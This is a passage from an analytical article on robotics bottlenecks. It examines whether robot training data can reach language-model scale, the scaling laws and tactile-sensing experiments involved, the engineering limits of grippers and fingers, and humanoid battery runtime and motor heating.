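| Nvidia's Human-1M | 1,000,000 | 114 | People, with their heads and hands tracked |

The largest dataset has thus grown about a hundredfold since Goldberg wrote. Potter cites Epoch AI's estimate that datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, a million hours would grow to 100,000 years' worth in about five years. But language companies mostly collected text that already existed, while somebody has to record every hour of data for robots.

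Most of the growth is also in recordings of people. Generalist says its pretraining data contains no robot data, although it referred to "data collection devices and robots" in its earlier announcement. The gap has therefore hardly narrowed by Goldberg's strict definition. Whether it has narrowed in practice depends on how much robots can learn from human movements.

### Whether robots need as much data as language models

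Levine thinks it is reasonable to guess that robots need as much experience as language models, but says nobody knows. When Patel asked how Physical Intelligence's data compared, Levine instead compared it with the datasets used to train models on several kinds of data at once, such as images and text. He said the company's data was between ten and a hundred times smaller, a much narrower gap than Goldberg's.

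The main reason to expect robots to need less data is that they start from models pretrained on images and text. Another is that skills can combine. Patel objected that language models pick up surprising abilities because the internet contains a bit of everything, while robot data contains only what someone decided to record. Levine replied that new abilities also come from combining old ones. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, though it has seen that alphabet used only for single words in dictionaries. Similarly, a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts put one back in the bin, though nobody had set out to teach it that. These are anecdotes, and putting back a T-shirt differs little from folding one.

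However, robot data is very repetitive. One camera frame looks almost exactly like the next, and the thousandth towel adds little to what a robot can learn from the first 999. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that physical conditions also multiply. Ten objects, ten positions, ten kinds of clutter and ten camera angles make 10,000 combinations, and practising each of the 40 conditions separately doesn't cover them.

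Goldberg made a broader version of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, which can form a vast number of sentences, but that the number of possible motions through space is far greater. However, a robot doesn't need examples of every motion, because moving a hand one millimetre further to the left usually changes nothing. The argument is much stronger when the robot is touching an object or about to touch one, since a millimetre can determine whether a key enters a lock.

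Levine thinks it is more useful to ask how much data robots need before they can start collecting their own by working. When Patel asked why the company didn't hire a hundred times as many operators, Levine said that more recordings of the same sort would teach the robot more tasks. But he said speed, reliability and sensible reactions to rare problems may need other kinds of data, and the company was still working out which. Generalist compared datasets from several suppliers and concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume.

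### Teleoperation and hand-held grippers

The great advantage of teleoperation over other ways of recording people at work is that the data comes from the robot's own joints and cameras, so it fits that robot exactly. But every hour of data takes up a person and a robot for an hour. Operators also move slowly because they can't feel the forces, often can't see well, and have to wait for the robot to respond. The recordings also tend to come from a narrow range of tasks and places.

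By Goldberg's measure, 100,000 robots steered by people could collect the equivalent of a language model's trillions of tokens in a year. Skild AI's claim that this is "mathematically unfeasible", even with a global workforce steering robots around the clock, is therefore too strong. But collecting the data would be extremely expensive, and much of it would be dull.

A cheaper method is to collect the data without a robot. A person does the task using a handheld gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached. The device records how the gripper moves and when it opens and closes. People can carry it anywhere, and Xiaomi's recordings come from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. Labelling all 100,000 hours by hand would have taken a great deal of work, so Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe what changed in each short clip. This took about two weeks.

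Data from a hand-held gripper leaves out the rest of the robot. A person can reach around a cupboard door that a robot's elbow would hit, and a robot's motors respond differently from muscles. Xiaomi therefore trained its model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. That total is far less than 100,000 hours, but Xiaomi's robots supplied slightly more hours than all the public datasets behind RoboJEPA combined.

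Generalist needed much less, as its second model, GEN-1, learned each new task from about one hour of robot data after pretraining on recordings from wearable devices. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), success averaged 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because Generalist compared the same model with and without it. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also used new training methods and learned from its own attempts.

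### Video of people

Goldberg puts the video on YouTube at about 35,000 years, which could fill a third of the gap if robots could learn from all of it. But much of it doesn't show anyone handling objects, and a flat image doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to solve this in the foreseeable future.

Companies now avoid part of the problem by recording new video with head-mounted cameras. Human-1M includes continuous tracking of the head and hands, which makes it easier to translate a person's movements into a robot's. As O’Shei points out, it still lacks data on the turning forces at the joints, touch and the limits of any particular robot's motors.

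Companies now pay for such footage and for processing it. The start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and says that three leading AI laboratories are among its customers, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026). One American customer of the video-analysis company Twelve Labs was asking it to process at least 7.3 million hours a year by September 2026, according to *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026). That is 833 years of video, though some footage may be processed more than once.

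Preparing video for use costs much more than recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put the cost at about 100 yuan an hour for filming and another 500 to 700 for preparing the footage. At seven yuan to the dollar, a finished hour costs roughly $85 to $115, and 100,000 years of video would cost $75 billion to $100 billion. That is no cheaper than the rough estimate for a robot fleet. Since most of the cost is preparation, automatic labelling like Xiaomi's could lower it a lot.

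The largest published test of human video comes from DYNA Robotics, the laundry company, which used no robot data to pretrain its DYNA-2 model. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the company pretrained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, then gave them some robot training and scored them on 14 tasks. The scores rose with the amount of video, from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million.

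Robot data seems to make human video more useful. Physical Intelligence tested whether robots that had learned to put eggs into cartons could also sort them by colour, which only the videos of people showed. The company found that this kind of transfer from human video appeared as it scaled up pretraining on robot data. Levine compares this to sport, where watching random matches for a year won't do much for your tennis, but watching helps if you already know you will be playing. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also combined human video with matched demonstrations by people and robots, and with further robot training. This gives some support to the idea that different kinds of data multiply each other's value, though not by anything close to a factor of five.

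### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator calculates how a robot and its surroundings move. Developers can run thousands of copies at once without breaking any hardware, and they can get the exact position of every object. But a policy trained in simulation performs worse when it runs on a real robot, a problem called the sim-to-real gap.

The gap between simulation and reality is small enough for flying, walking and even backflips, but large for manipulation. Gripping a glass depends on where the fingers touch it, how they deform and how slippery the surface is at a microscopic scale, all of which are hard to measure and model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, and that a simulation with such an error still looks realistic.

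One remedy is to vary the friction, weights and lighting at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on any one setting. That helps if the real values lie within the simulated range, but not if the simulator leaves out something important, such as the way two layers of cloth cling together. Another remedy is to mix in real data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* describes an Nvidia experiment in which researchers turned ten real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. Because the 1,000 are variations on the same ten, they probably add more new positions and backgrounds than new skills.

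### Working robots and the data flywheel

Robots in commercial use can record real data while they bring in revenue. Factories had over four million industrial robots in 2023, but companies save little of their data, and most of it would show the same task, such as a weld, repeated many times. General-purpose robots would produce the most useful data, but they don't exist yet.

Levine's answer is a data flywheel, in which working robots produce data that improves robots, so that more of them get work. For it to start, several things have to be true:

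- The robot does something that people actually want, well enough that they keep using it. The narrower the job, the sooner this can happen.
- Its mistakes are cheap and easy to notice. A badly folded T-shirt is both, while a driverless car can't learn by crashing.
- Someone or something shows the robot what it should have done. People working beside it have good reason to help, and can do so by talking to it.
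- The data is varied enough to improve the robot at more than its current job.

Patel objected that chatbots already have huge numbers of users but haven't learned every job in the economy. Levine replied that chatbots do have a flywheel, but it depends on people studying how the models behave and adjusting them. So besides putting a lot of robots to work, developers have to find a reliable way to learn from what happens.

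Goldberg agrees about the flywheel but thinks narrow commercial robots, built with plenty of engineering, must come first. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data. That works out to roughly 500 packages an hour per machine, and each machine drops a few of those. Ambi used the data to help it move on to stacking packages, and Waymo's data helped its cars learn to merge on highways.

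These flywheels exist, but they produce data slowly. At 22 years of data every four years, Ambi would need about 18,000 years to close the gap, and all of the data would be about packages. Levine's version is meant to be faster because one model would control many kinds of robot, so data from folding boxes might help a robot make coffee. Neither Levine nor Goldberg has yet shown a flywheel that enabled a robot to go from one job to many unrelated ones.

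### What scaling laws have measured

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. In its simplest form,

E = aD^(−α)

where E is the error, D is the amount of data, and a and α are constants fitted to experiments. The exponent α sets how quickly data pays off. To cut the error by a factor of r, you need r^(1/α) times as much data.

A modest difference in α can move a forecast by decades. Suppose a robot fails half the time and its owner wants it to fail 1% of the time, a fiftyfold cut. If α is 0.5, that takes 50² = 2,500 times the data. If α is 0.3, it takes 50^(1/0.3), or about 460,000 times. A robot that started with 100 hours of data would need 250,000 hours in the first case, slightly less than Generalist had in 2025, and 46 million hours (over 5,000 years) in the second.

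Unfortunately, the studies measured different things:

| Study | What increased | What fell | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Pretraining recordings | Error in predicting the next movement | Not stated in the text |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Pretraining, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Error in predicting movements; failures on real robots | Not fitted; failures imply about 0.3 |
| Zholus and colleagues (RoboJEPA) | Computation used in training | Error in predicting what the cameras will show | 0.15 on real robots, 0.10 in simulation |
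| Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations of one task | Failures in simulation | 0.06 to 0.72 |

Generalist's formula, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, is the same law with the constant written differently. Generalist fitted it to models it had trained further on particular kinds of work, such as sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16 sets of tasks and raised success rates in tests on real robots. But without a value for α, outsiders can't work out how much data a given improvement would take.

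Xiaomi tested its robots on four tasks, such as tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects they hadn't seen. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, and 75% with 20,000 hours. The eightfold increase in data cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%, which implies an α of about 0.3. The last doubling of the data raised the success rate by six percentage points. Xiaomi didn't run this comparison on its full 100,000 hours.

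Zholus and colleagues measured computation rather than data, so their exponents can't be used in the same calculation. Their simple law also includes a floor below which the error can't fall. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 100 times as much computation. A more complicated law, in which the exponent changes with scale, better predicted the results of the largest models. It suggested that these models were already close to the floor for their current data and training.

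*The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range, using simulated arms trained on up to a few thousand demonstrations. When an arm had to put a peg into a hole with 10 millimetres of clearance, α was 0.72, so halving the failures took 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres of clearance, α was 0.19, and halving them took about 38 times as many.

They also fitted a law for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate at a precision of P millimetres:

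log N = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are constants, and c is the finest precision that the whole system can reach. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the amount of data needed. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Without the camera on the wrist it was 3.85, so if the law holds, no amount of data would have let that arm insert a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance. Cleaner demonstrations, in which the peg went straight in without hesitant corrections, lowered c to 1.27. Better sensors and demonstrations can therefore allow a level of precision that more data can't, though nobody has yet checked this law on a real robot.

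### Why a lower error may not mean fewer failures

Most of these laws describe prediction error, but customers care about how often robots fail. Xu and colleagues found that prediction error didn't reliably indicate how often robots succeeded.

The error is an average over every moment of a task, but success usually depends on only a few of them. If a robot sends 1,000 commands to move a cup and only the ten around the grasp matter, a model can halve its error on the other 990 and still drop the cup just as often. A model can also score badly for taking a different path from the demonstrator's, even if its path works just as well.

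Tolerances also make the relation uneven. Suppose a key enters a lock if the hand is within 3 millimetres of the right place, and the hand's errors follow a bell curve. If their typical size (the standard deviation) is 30 millimetres, the robot fails 92% of the time, and halving the errors only lowers that to 84%. But at 3 millimetres, halving the errors cuts failures from 32% to 5%, and halving them again makes failures very rare. So steady progress in prediction can look like no progress for years and then like a breakthrough. This may have happened with DYNA-2's lockbox key.

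Failure rates on real robots are therefore a better basis for extrapolation, and Xiaomi's are among the few available. With an α of 0.3, cutting failures from 25% to 1% would take about 46,000 times Xiaomi's 20,000 hours of data. That is over 900 million hours, or roughly 100,000 years, the same as Goldberg's figure. With an α of 0.5, it would take about 1,400 years. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both extrapolate by a factor of hundreds or thousands from data that span only an eightfold range, and failures may fall faster once errors drop below the tolerances.

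They also apply to the hardest way to use a robot, putting it in an unfamiliar room with no further training. GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with half a million hours of pretraining and about one hour of robot data for each task. A factory can easily supply that hour for every new job, but a household with hundreds of chores probably can't. The shortage of data should therefore delay home robots much more than factory robots.

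## Whether robot hands and touch sensors are good enough

Collecting more data doesn't help a robot learn about something no sensor recorded, and Brooks thinks this is the trouble with training humanoids on video of people's hands. The video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip. When Brooks made this argument in September 2025, Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train robots this way. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores such as folding T-shirts.

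### Brooks's argument from touch

The case that Brooks makes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture those signals and prepare them for a computer.
2. Nobody has comparable technology for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. So robots that learn from video alone won't become dexterous.

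The first premise rests on the history of speech, image and text data. To fit more calls on a wire, telephone engineers worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Speech recognition still begins by cutting sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splitting each one into frequency bands. Image networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Text is itself a way to convey language to people elsewhere. People could already understand stored speech, images and text, so the data had to contain the necessary information. Touch has no equivalent, because nobody can record what a pianist's fingertips feel and play it back to a student.

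On the third premise, Brooks notes that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation, which helps people feel shapes and textures. Others detect stretching of the skin or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also register length and tension.

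His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand, and the task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn the match the right way round.

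### Whether a machine needs touch because people do

The match test shows that touch helps people who are used to having it. A reader named Oliver, who also works on robot hands, objected in the comments that the woman had relied on touch all her life and still found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. Oliver expects that practice would bring her close to her normal speed. Oliver's laboratory has built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly without sensors, because the material gives way where it needs to. Even so, Oliver agrees with Brooks about humanoids and thinks dexterity will eventually require sensing.

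A simpler problem with the test is that the woman did light the match. When another reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, Brooks replied that he was "not arguing about speed" but about whether current approaches could learn the tasks at all. The videos are good evidence that losing touch makes people slow and clumsy, but much weaker evidence that it makes a task impossible.

A third reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Without touch, nobody could reach into a bag's inner pocket, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one. This is a good argument against companies that promise robots for every manual job, but many jobs don't require finding objects by feel.

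The objection based on language models is harder to answer. Many researchers expected that a machine would have to experience the things words refer to in order to master language, yet language models learned to write fluently from text alone. Perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch in the same way. Brooks didn't respond to the reader who raised this, although he admitted in the essay that the success of language models was a surprise. He could have said that a video of hands leaves out what the hands feel, whereas text contains everything a reader gets from a page.

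But teleoperation suggests that cameras often provide enough information. Operators who see through a robot's cameras and feel almost nothing can still fold laundry with it. The roboticist Russ Tedrake says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it. Brooks considers a signal good enough if a person can work with it, and by his own standard, camera images are good enough for many chores. However, the operator also draws on a lifetime of touch, and knows roughly how peanut butter resists a knife without having to feel it.

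The strongest evidence against Brooks is that robots with simple grippers have done tasks that seemed to need touch. The robots that turned a key and spread peanut butter in Benjie Holson's challenges had no force sensors. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that they also turned a sock inside out, and that most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. Holson told *Scientific American* that a wrist camera close to the fingers can partly replace force sensors, because the policy can infer forces from images of the rubber fingertips bending and the bread squashing under the knife.

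These robots still failed about half the time. They also learned from demonstrations recorded through their own cameras, so their results don't show that robots can learn from video of people alone. DYNA-2 comes closer to refuting Brooks. It opened a lockbox with a key after training on a million hours of video of people, though it also had some robot training.

### The same policy with and without touch

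Experiments can test the third premise more directly by training a policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with touch data and once without. Yang, Tangri and colleagues did this at the Toyota Research Institute (*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, 2026), using a robot arm with cheap pressure pads on the inside of its gripper. They ran 1,000 trials and always kept two cameras on, separate from the wrist camera.

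| Task | Neither wrist camera nor touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a rigid block | – | 60% | – | 60% |
| Place a sponge without squashing it | – | 76% | – | 88% |
| Place a block in a tight space | – | 50% | – | 63% |
| Put a straw through a cup lid | – | 43% | – | 65% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |

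Touch made no difference with the rigid block, and the gains on the other two placing tasks were small enough to be due to chance. It helped most with the bag, which is close to Brooks's example. But with a wrist camera and no touch sensors, the robot still got the marker half the time. On the last three tasks, a wrist camera gave roughly half the improvement that touch did, which supports Holson's idea that a camera can partly replace touch.

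In the wiping task, touch helped the robot pick up the eraser and then keep it against the board. Once it had picked up the eraser, the robot finished the job in 43 of 48 attempts with touch, compared with 13 of 23 without touch or a wrist camera. The experiment used only one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per policy, so the exact success rates could easily differ in another experiment.

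Robots that rely on cameras alone do worst when a tool separates their fingers from the object. In *DexTacWAM* (2026), every policy that used only cameras scored 10 or less at holding things with tongs. The model that also used touch averaged about 71 across six tasks.

A robot can also use touch to detect that it has failed, which it must do before it can try again. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube that was hard to see. It tried again after a miss when it had touch data, but otherwise it ran out of time without retrying. On the other tasks, where the objects were easier to see, it retried with or without touch data.

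### Why adding a sensor may not help

Other results are much less encouraging. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, compared two camera-only policies with versions of them that used touch. They gave each policy 30 attempts at each task:

| Task | Diffusion Policy | Its touch version | π0.5 | Its touch version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 8 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
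| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Plug in a charger | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 30 | 29 | 30 | 29 |

This comparison isolates the effect of touch less well than Toyota's, because the touch versions also differed in design and, in one case, in pretraining. But Xiang and colleagues found specific reasons for the poor results. The sensors covered only the inner fingertips, so they missed collisions with the backs of the fingers. The people recording demonstrations felt around for the holes when plugging in the charger, but the policies never learned to do this. When the Allen key slipped in the gripper, the policies often stopped, apparently mistaking the slip for a sign that the screw was tight.

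Touch did help one policy when the door was changed. The policies had trained on a knob that had to turn 60 degrees. When an identical-looking knob had to turn 80 degrees, one touch policy turned it further and opened the door in 53% of attempts, while the other three policies almost always failed. But when the knob was 5 millimetres narrower, all four policies failed every time because they didn't close the gripper far enough.

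The way a model learns from touch seems to matter as much as whether it has a sensor. *TacInno* (2026) reports these success rates on real robots:

| Task | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe a board | 88% | 62% |
| Insert a plug | 38% | 14% |
| Lift a can | 74% | 52% |
| Unscrew a cap | 82% | 78% |

The average was 70.5% with touch and 51.5% without. When the researchers kept the sensor but removed an extra training objective, which required the model to predict a coded version of the touch signal, the average fell to 47.5%, lower than without touch.

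Two other experiments also found that models did better when they predicted touch than when they only received touch data. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a model that predicted future touch succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 42% when it received touch data without predicting it and 26% when it did neither. On the wiping-type tasks in *VT-WAM* (2026), a model that predicted how contact would change succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 33% for one that only received touch data and 37% for one that used only cameras. The researchers were testing their own methods, which may exaggerate the gains, but the results give some support to LeCun's view that robots should learn to predict what happens next.

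Robots may also need touch more in training than at work. *UniTacVLA* (2026) found that a model trained with touch still did well when it had no touch signal during the task. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that learned from touch but then used only cameras. In simulation, it inserted a tube in 92% of attempts, but in only 58% when the camera conditions changed. If this works on real robots, a company could put delicate sensors on a few robots that collect data and leave them off the thousands it sells. The company would still need touch data, so these results don't support training on video alone.

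### How touch sensors work

Two of the four main kinds of touch sensor are resistive and magnetic. A resistive sensor contains a material whose electrical resistance changes when something presses on it. The simplest ones measure only the total force, while others have a grid of sensing points. In a liquid-metal version, pressure squeezes narrow channels of metal inside rubber, which raises their resistance. A magnetic sensor has small magnets embedded in soft material and a chip underneath that measures how the magnets move. It detects both direct pressure and sideways forces, such as the drag of an object about to slip.

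A camera-based sensor has a tiny camera behind a soft membrane, and software works out the forces from how the membrane deforms. It gives very detailed readings but takes up a lot of room in a finger. A contact microphone picks up the vibrations of knocks and slips but can't measure the force of a steady grip.

Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, tried six of these sensors. Each pair of percentages below shows success with cameras only and then with touch added, from 10 or 20 attempts each:

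| Sensor | Price | Move a can of unknown weight | Insert a plug | Turn a container on a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive, one reading | $5 | 50%, 50% | – | 60%, 80% |
| Resistive grid | $35 | 70%, 85% | 10%, 30% | – |
| Liquid metal | $5 | 50%, 75% | – | – |
| Magnetic | $35 | 85%, 90% | 30%, 70% | 50%, 80% |
| Contact microphone | $27 | 65%, 90% | 20%, 70% | – |
| Camera-based | $965 | 95%, 80% | – | 20%, 70% |

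The $965 sensor did no better than the cheaper ones, and robots were worse at moving the can with its touch data than without it. Price alone therefore doesn't explain why so few robots have touch. The sensor's surface also mattered. With touch data switched off, robots with soft, grippy coverings moved the can successfully 81% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with slippery ones. Some of the benefit people attribute to touch sensing may therefore come from better grip.

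The resistive grid has 384 sensing points and the camera-based sensor has 76,800 pixels, compared with Brooks's figure of about 1,000 receptors in a human fingertip. Robots have enough sensing points at the fingertip but lack coverage of the rest of the hand, and no sensor in the test combined fine detail with the microphone's sensitivity to fast vibrations.

Touch sensors also have durability problems. Holson says touch technology is more delicate than cameras and far behind them. Xiang and colleagues had to cover their sensors with a protective layer to reduce wear. Yang and colleagues found that readings shifted when they replaced a pad. A policy trained on the old pad's signals may therefore respond wrongly to the new pad's. Zorin and colleagues found that the resistive grid's resting reading drifted within an hour.

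Brooks's second premise, that touch lacks established ways to capture and prepare data, is still mostly true. Researchers have started to borrow methods from speech and image processing. Zorin and colleagues turned the microphone's signal into a chart of frequencies over time, much as speech engineers do, and Yang and colleagues fed pressure maps into a network trained on photographs. But there is no standard method yet. When Zorin and colleagues processed the resistive grid's readings as images, success with the can fell from 85% to between 45% and 50%, although the same type of pad worked well with an image network at Toyota.

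### Measuring force through the motors

A robot can also sense force without any skin. In some modern electric motors, the current is closely proportional to the force, so the robot can estimate the force by measuring the current. Brooks doesn't think this is enough for dexterity, because some of the sensing has to happen in the material that touches the object.

Sensing force is useful only if the robot can also control it. For more than 40 years, engineers have done this by making an arm behave as if it had a spring attached. The force is then

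F = k(x* − x)

where x* is the position the arm is aiming for, x is where it actually is, and k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose a robot writes on a whiteboard and aims for a point 1 centimetre behind the surface. With a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre, the pen presses with 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple. If the robot misjudges the board's position by 5 millimetres, the force changes by only 1 newton. A stiff arm with k at 20,000 would turn the same mistake into an extra 100 newtons and crush the pen.

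Most vision-language-action models output positions, not forces. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, told Quanta Magazine that her team had been surprised by how much robots could do with position control. A common way to work without force control is to move slowly, which is part of the reason Boston Dynamics' Atlas is so slow when it grasps car parts. Scott Kuindersma, who used to work on Atlas, accepts that many useful tasks don't need force control, but thinks no useful autonomous humanoid will manage with position control alone.

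Tedrake disagrees, saying that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". Evidence from teleoperation supports him only for tasks that operators can do through the robot. Better hands and sensors matter most for the tasks that operators can't do.

### Grippers, suction cups and fingers

The German manufacturer Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of the two-fingered parallel gripper. The other common type of robot hand uses suction cups powered by compressed air. Suction works so well on parcels that, according to Brooks, shippers and robot makers have adapted to each other, and soft packaging is now easier to pick up with suction than in any other way. But a suction cup needs a surface it can seal against, so it can't pick up a bunch of keys.

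Parallel grippers can do far more than their design suggests, but they are bad at holding several objects while picking up another, as people do when they gather loose screws. They also struggle to change their grip on an object without putting it down. A person picks up an Allen key with the fingertips and then shifts it into a firmer grip to turn it, while a two-fingered gripper can do little more than let the key slide or push it against something. A second gripper helps. Physical Intelligence's robot used one to turn a key around in mid-air.

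Some limits come from the gripper's shape. Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt Holson's dress-shirt challenge because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. More data or a sense of touch wouldn't have helped with either task.

Hands with several jointed fingers could overcome many of these limits, and DeepMind's humanoid has used a pair to tie a trash bag, though not reliably. But Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

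### Why durable fingers are hard to build

A robot finger has to be both thin and strong. Suppose it is 8 centimetres long and must press with 20 newtons at the tip, about the force needed to hold up a two-kilogram weight. The knuckle then needs a turning force of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 newton-metres. If a motor small enough for the hand supplies a hundredth of that, it needs gearing of 100 to 1.

Gearing makes the finger strong but also easier to break. A knock to the fingertip has to spin the motor backwards through the gears, which multiply the motor's resistance to sudden movement by the square of the gear ratio. At 100 to 1, the resistance is 10,000 times as great, so the gear teeth take much of the blow. Friction in the gears also hides small contact forces, which makes the motor a poor touch sensor. Engineers solved a similar problem in robot legs by using larger motors with less gearing,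 but a finger has no room for larger motors. Engineers can instead put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, but the cables stretch and wear.

A hand also has many parts that can fail. If it has 20 joints and each has a 99% chance of lasting a year, the whole hand has an 82% chance. A parallel gripper may have a single motor. Either would have to close about 2.6 million times a year in a job with one grasp every ten seconds for 20 hours a day. Learning by trial and error makes failures more likely, because a robot that is still learning constantly bumps into things.

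Robots will therefore probably take on the jobs that most need fingers, such as buttoning shirts and sorting small parts by feel, later than jobs that a gripper can do. A factory can often avoid the problem by redesigning a part so that a two-fingered gripper can hold it, as shippers did with soft parcels. Households are unlikely to make similar changes, such as replacing the buttons on their clothes.

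## What a robot's body needs: power, computing and safety

A robot hand can work only while the rest of the body has power, stays cool and doesn't fall and hurt someone. Power is the easiest requirement to meet, because a factory can buy spare batteries or robots. Heat is harder to manage, and safety near people may delay humanoids the longest.

### How long a humanoid can work

The Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, so the robot uses an average of 2,300 ÷ 5 = 460 watts. Charging time matters more than the price of electricity, which is well under a dollar for a full charge. At the stated charging rate of 2 kilowatts, a full charge takes at least 1.15 hours.

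Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, runs for only 90 minutes but recharges in nine minutes, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). This fits the company's target of more than 20 working hours a day, which *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported a month earlier.

If a robot runs for r hours and charges for c hours, a factory needs (r + c)/r robots to keep one at work around the clock:

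| Robot | Runs for | Charges in | Work in 24 hours | Robots per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | 1.15 hours | 19.5 hours | 1.23 |
| Digit 5 | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 21.8 hours | 1.10 |
| Made-up prototype | 2 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 2 |

The prototype's runtime is realistic. At a humanoid robot summit in Stuttgart in September 2026, André Scholz of Siemens said that most prototypes run for two to four hours, while factories run two or three consecutive shifts of eight to twelve hours (Forberg 2026, *The industrial keynotes were the substance*). Runtime also depends on what the robot is doing. Tesla's second-generation Optimus has a battery as big as Figure's but lasts about two hours in active use, which implies an average power draw of about 1,150 watts.

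Siemens wants robots to be available 95% of the time, so that they pay for themselves in two to three years. If charging counts as downtime, Figure 03 is available 81% of the time and Digit 5 is available 91% of the time. Digit would have to charge in under five minutes to reach 95%. Frequent charging also wears out batteries. A Digit working around the clock would charge 14 or 15 times a day, or about 5,300 times a year, and many lithium-ion batteries last only one or two thousand full charges.

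Swapping batteries avoids most of this. Boston Dynamics' Atlas has two batteries and changes them itself, so it can keep working while spares charge. A spare battery should also cost far less than a spare robot.

A bigger battery adds weight for the motors to carry and makes a worse fire. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that some industry standards treat anything above 1 kilowatt-hour as a large battery, of a kind normally limited to commercial and industrial sites. Figure 03's battery is more than twice that size, and its maker, Figure, wants to sell robots for homes. Figure designed the pack so that no flames escape if one cell fails, and has published a test in which it deliberately overheated a cell.

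### Why motors overheat

A motor's heat rises with the square of its current, so doubling the load roughly quadruples the heat. A motor also heats up even when the robot is only holding a box still.

A simple model of a motor's temperature is

T = T₀ + PR(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where T₀ is the room's temperature, P is the heat in watts, R is how many degrees the motor warms for each watt, t is the time, and τ is how slowly it warms up. Suppose the room is at 20°C, R is 2.5 and τ is 15 minutes. A motor that gives off 20 watts settles at 70°C and can go on all day. At twice the load it gives off 80 watts and heads for 220°C. If its limit is 90°C, it has to stop after six and a half minutes.

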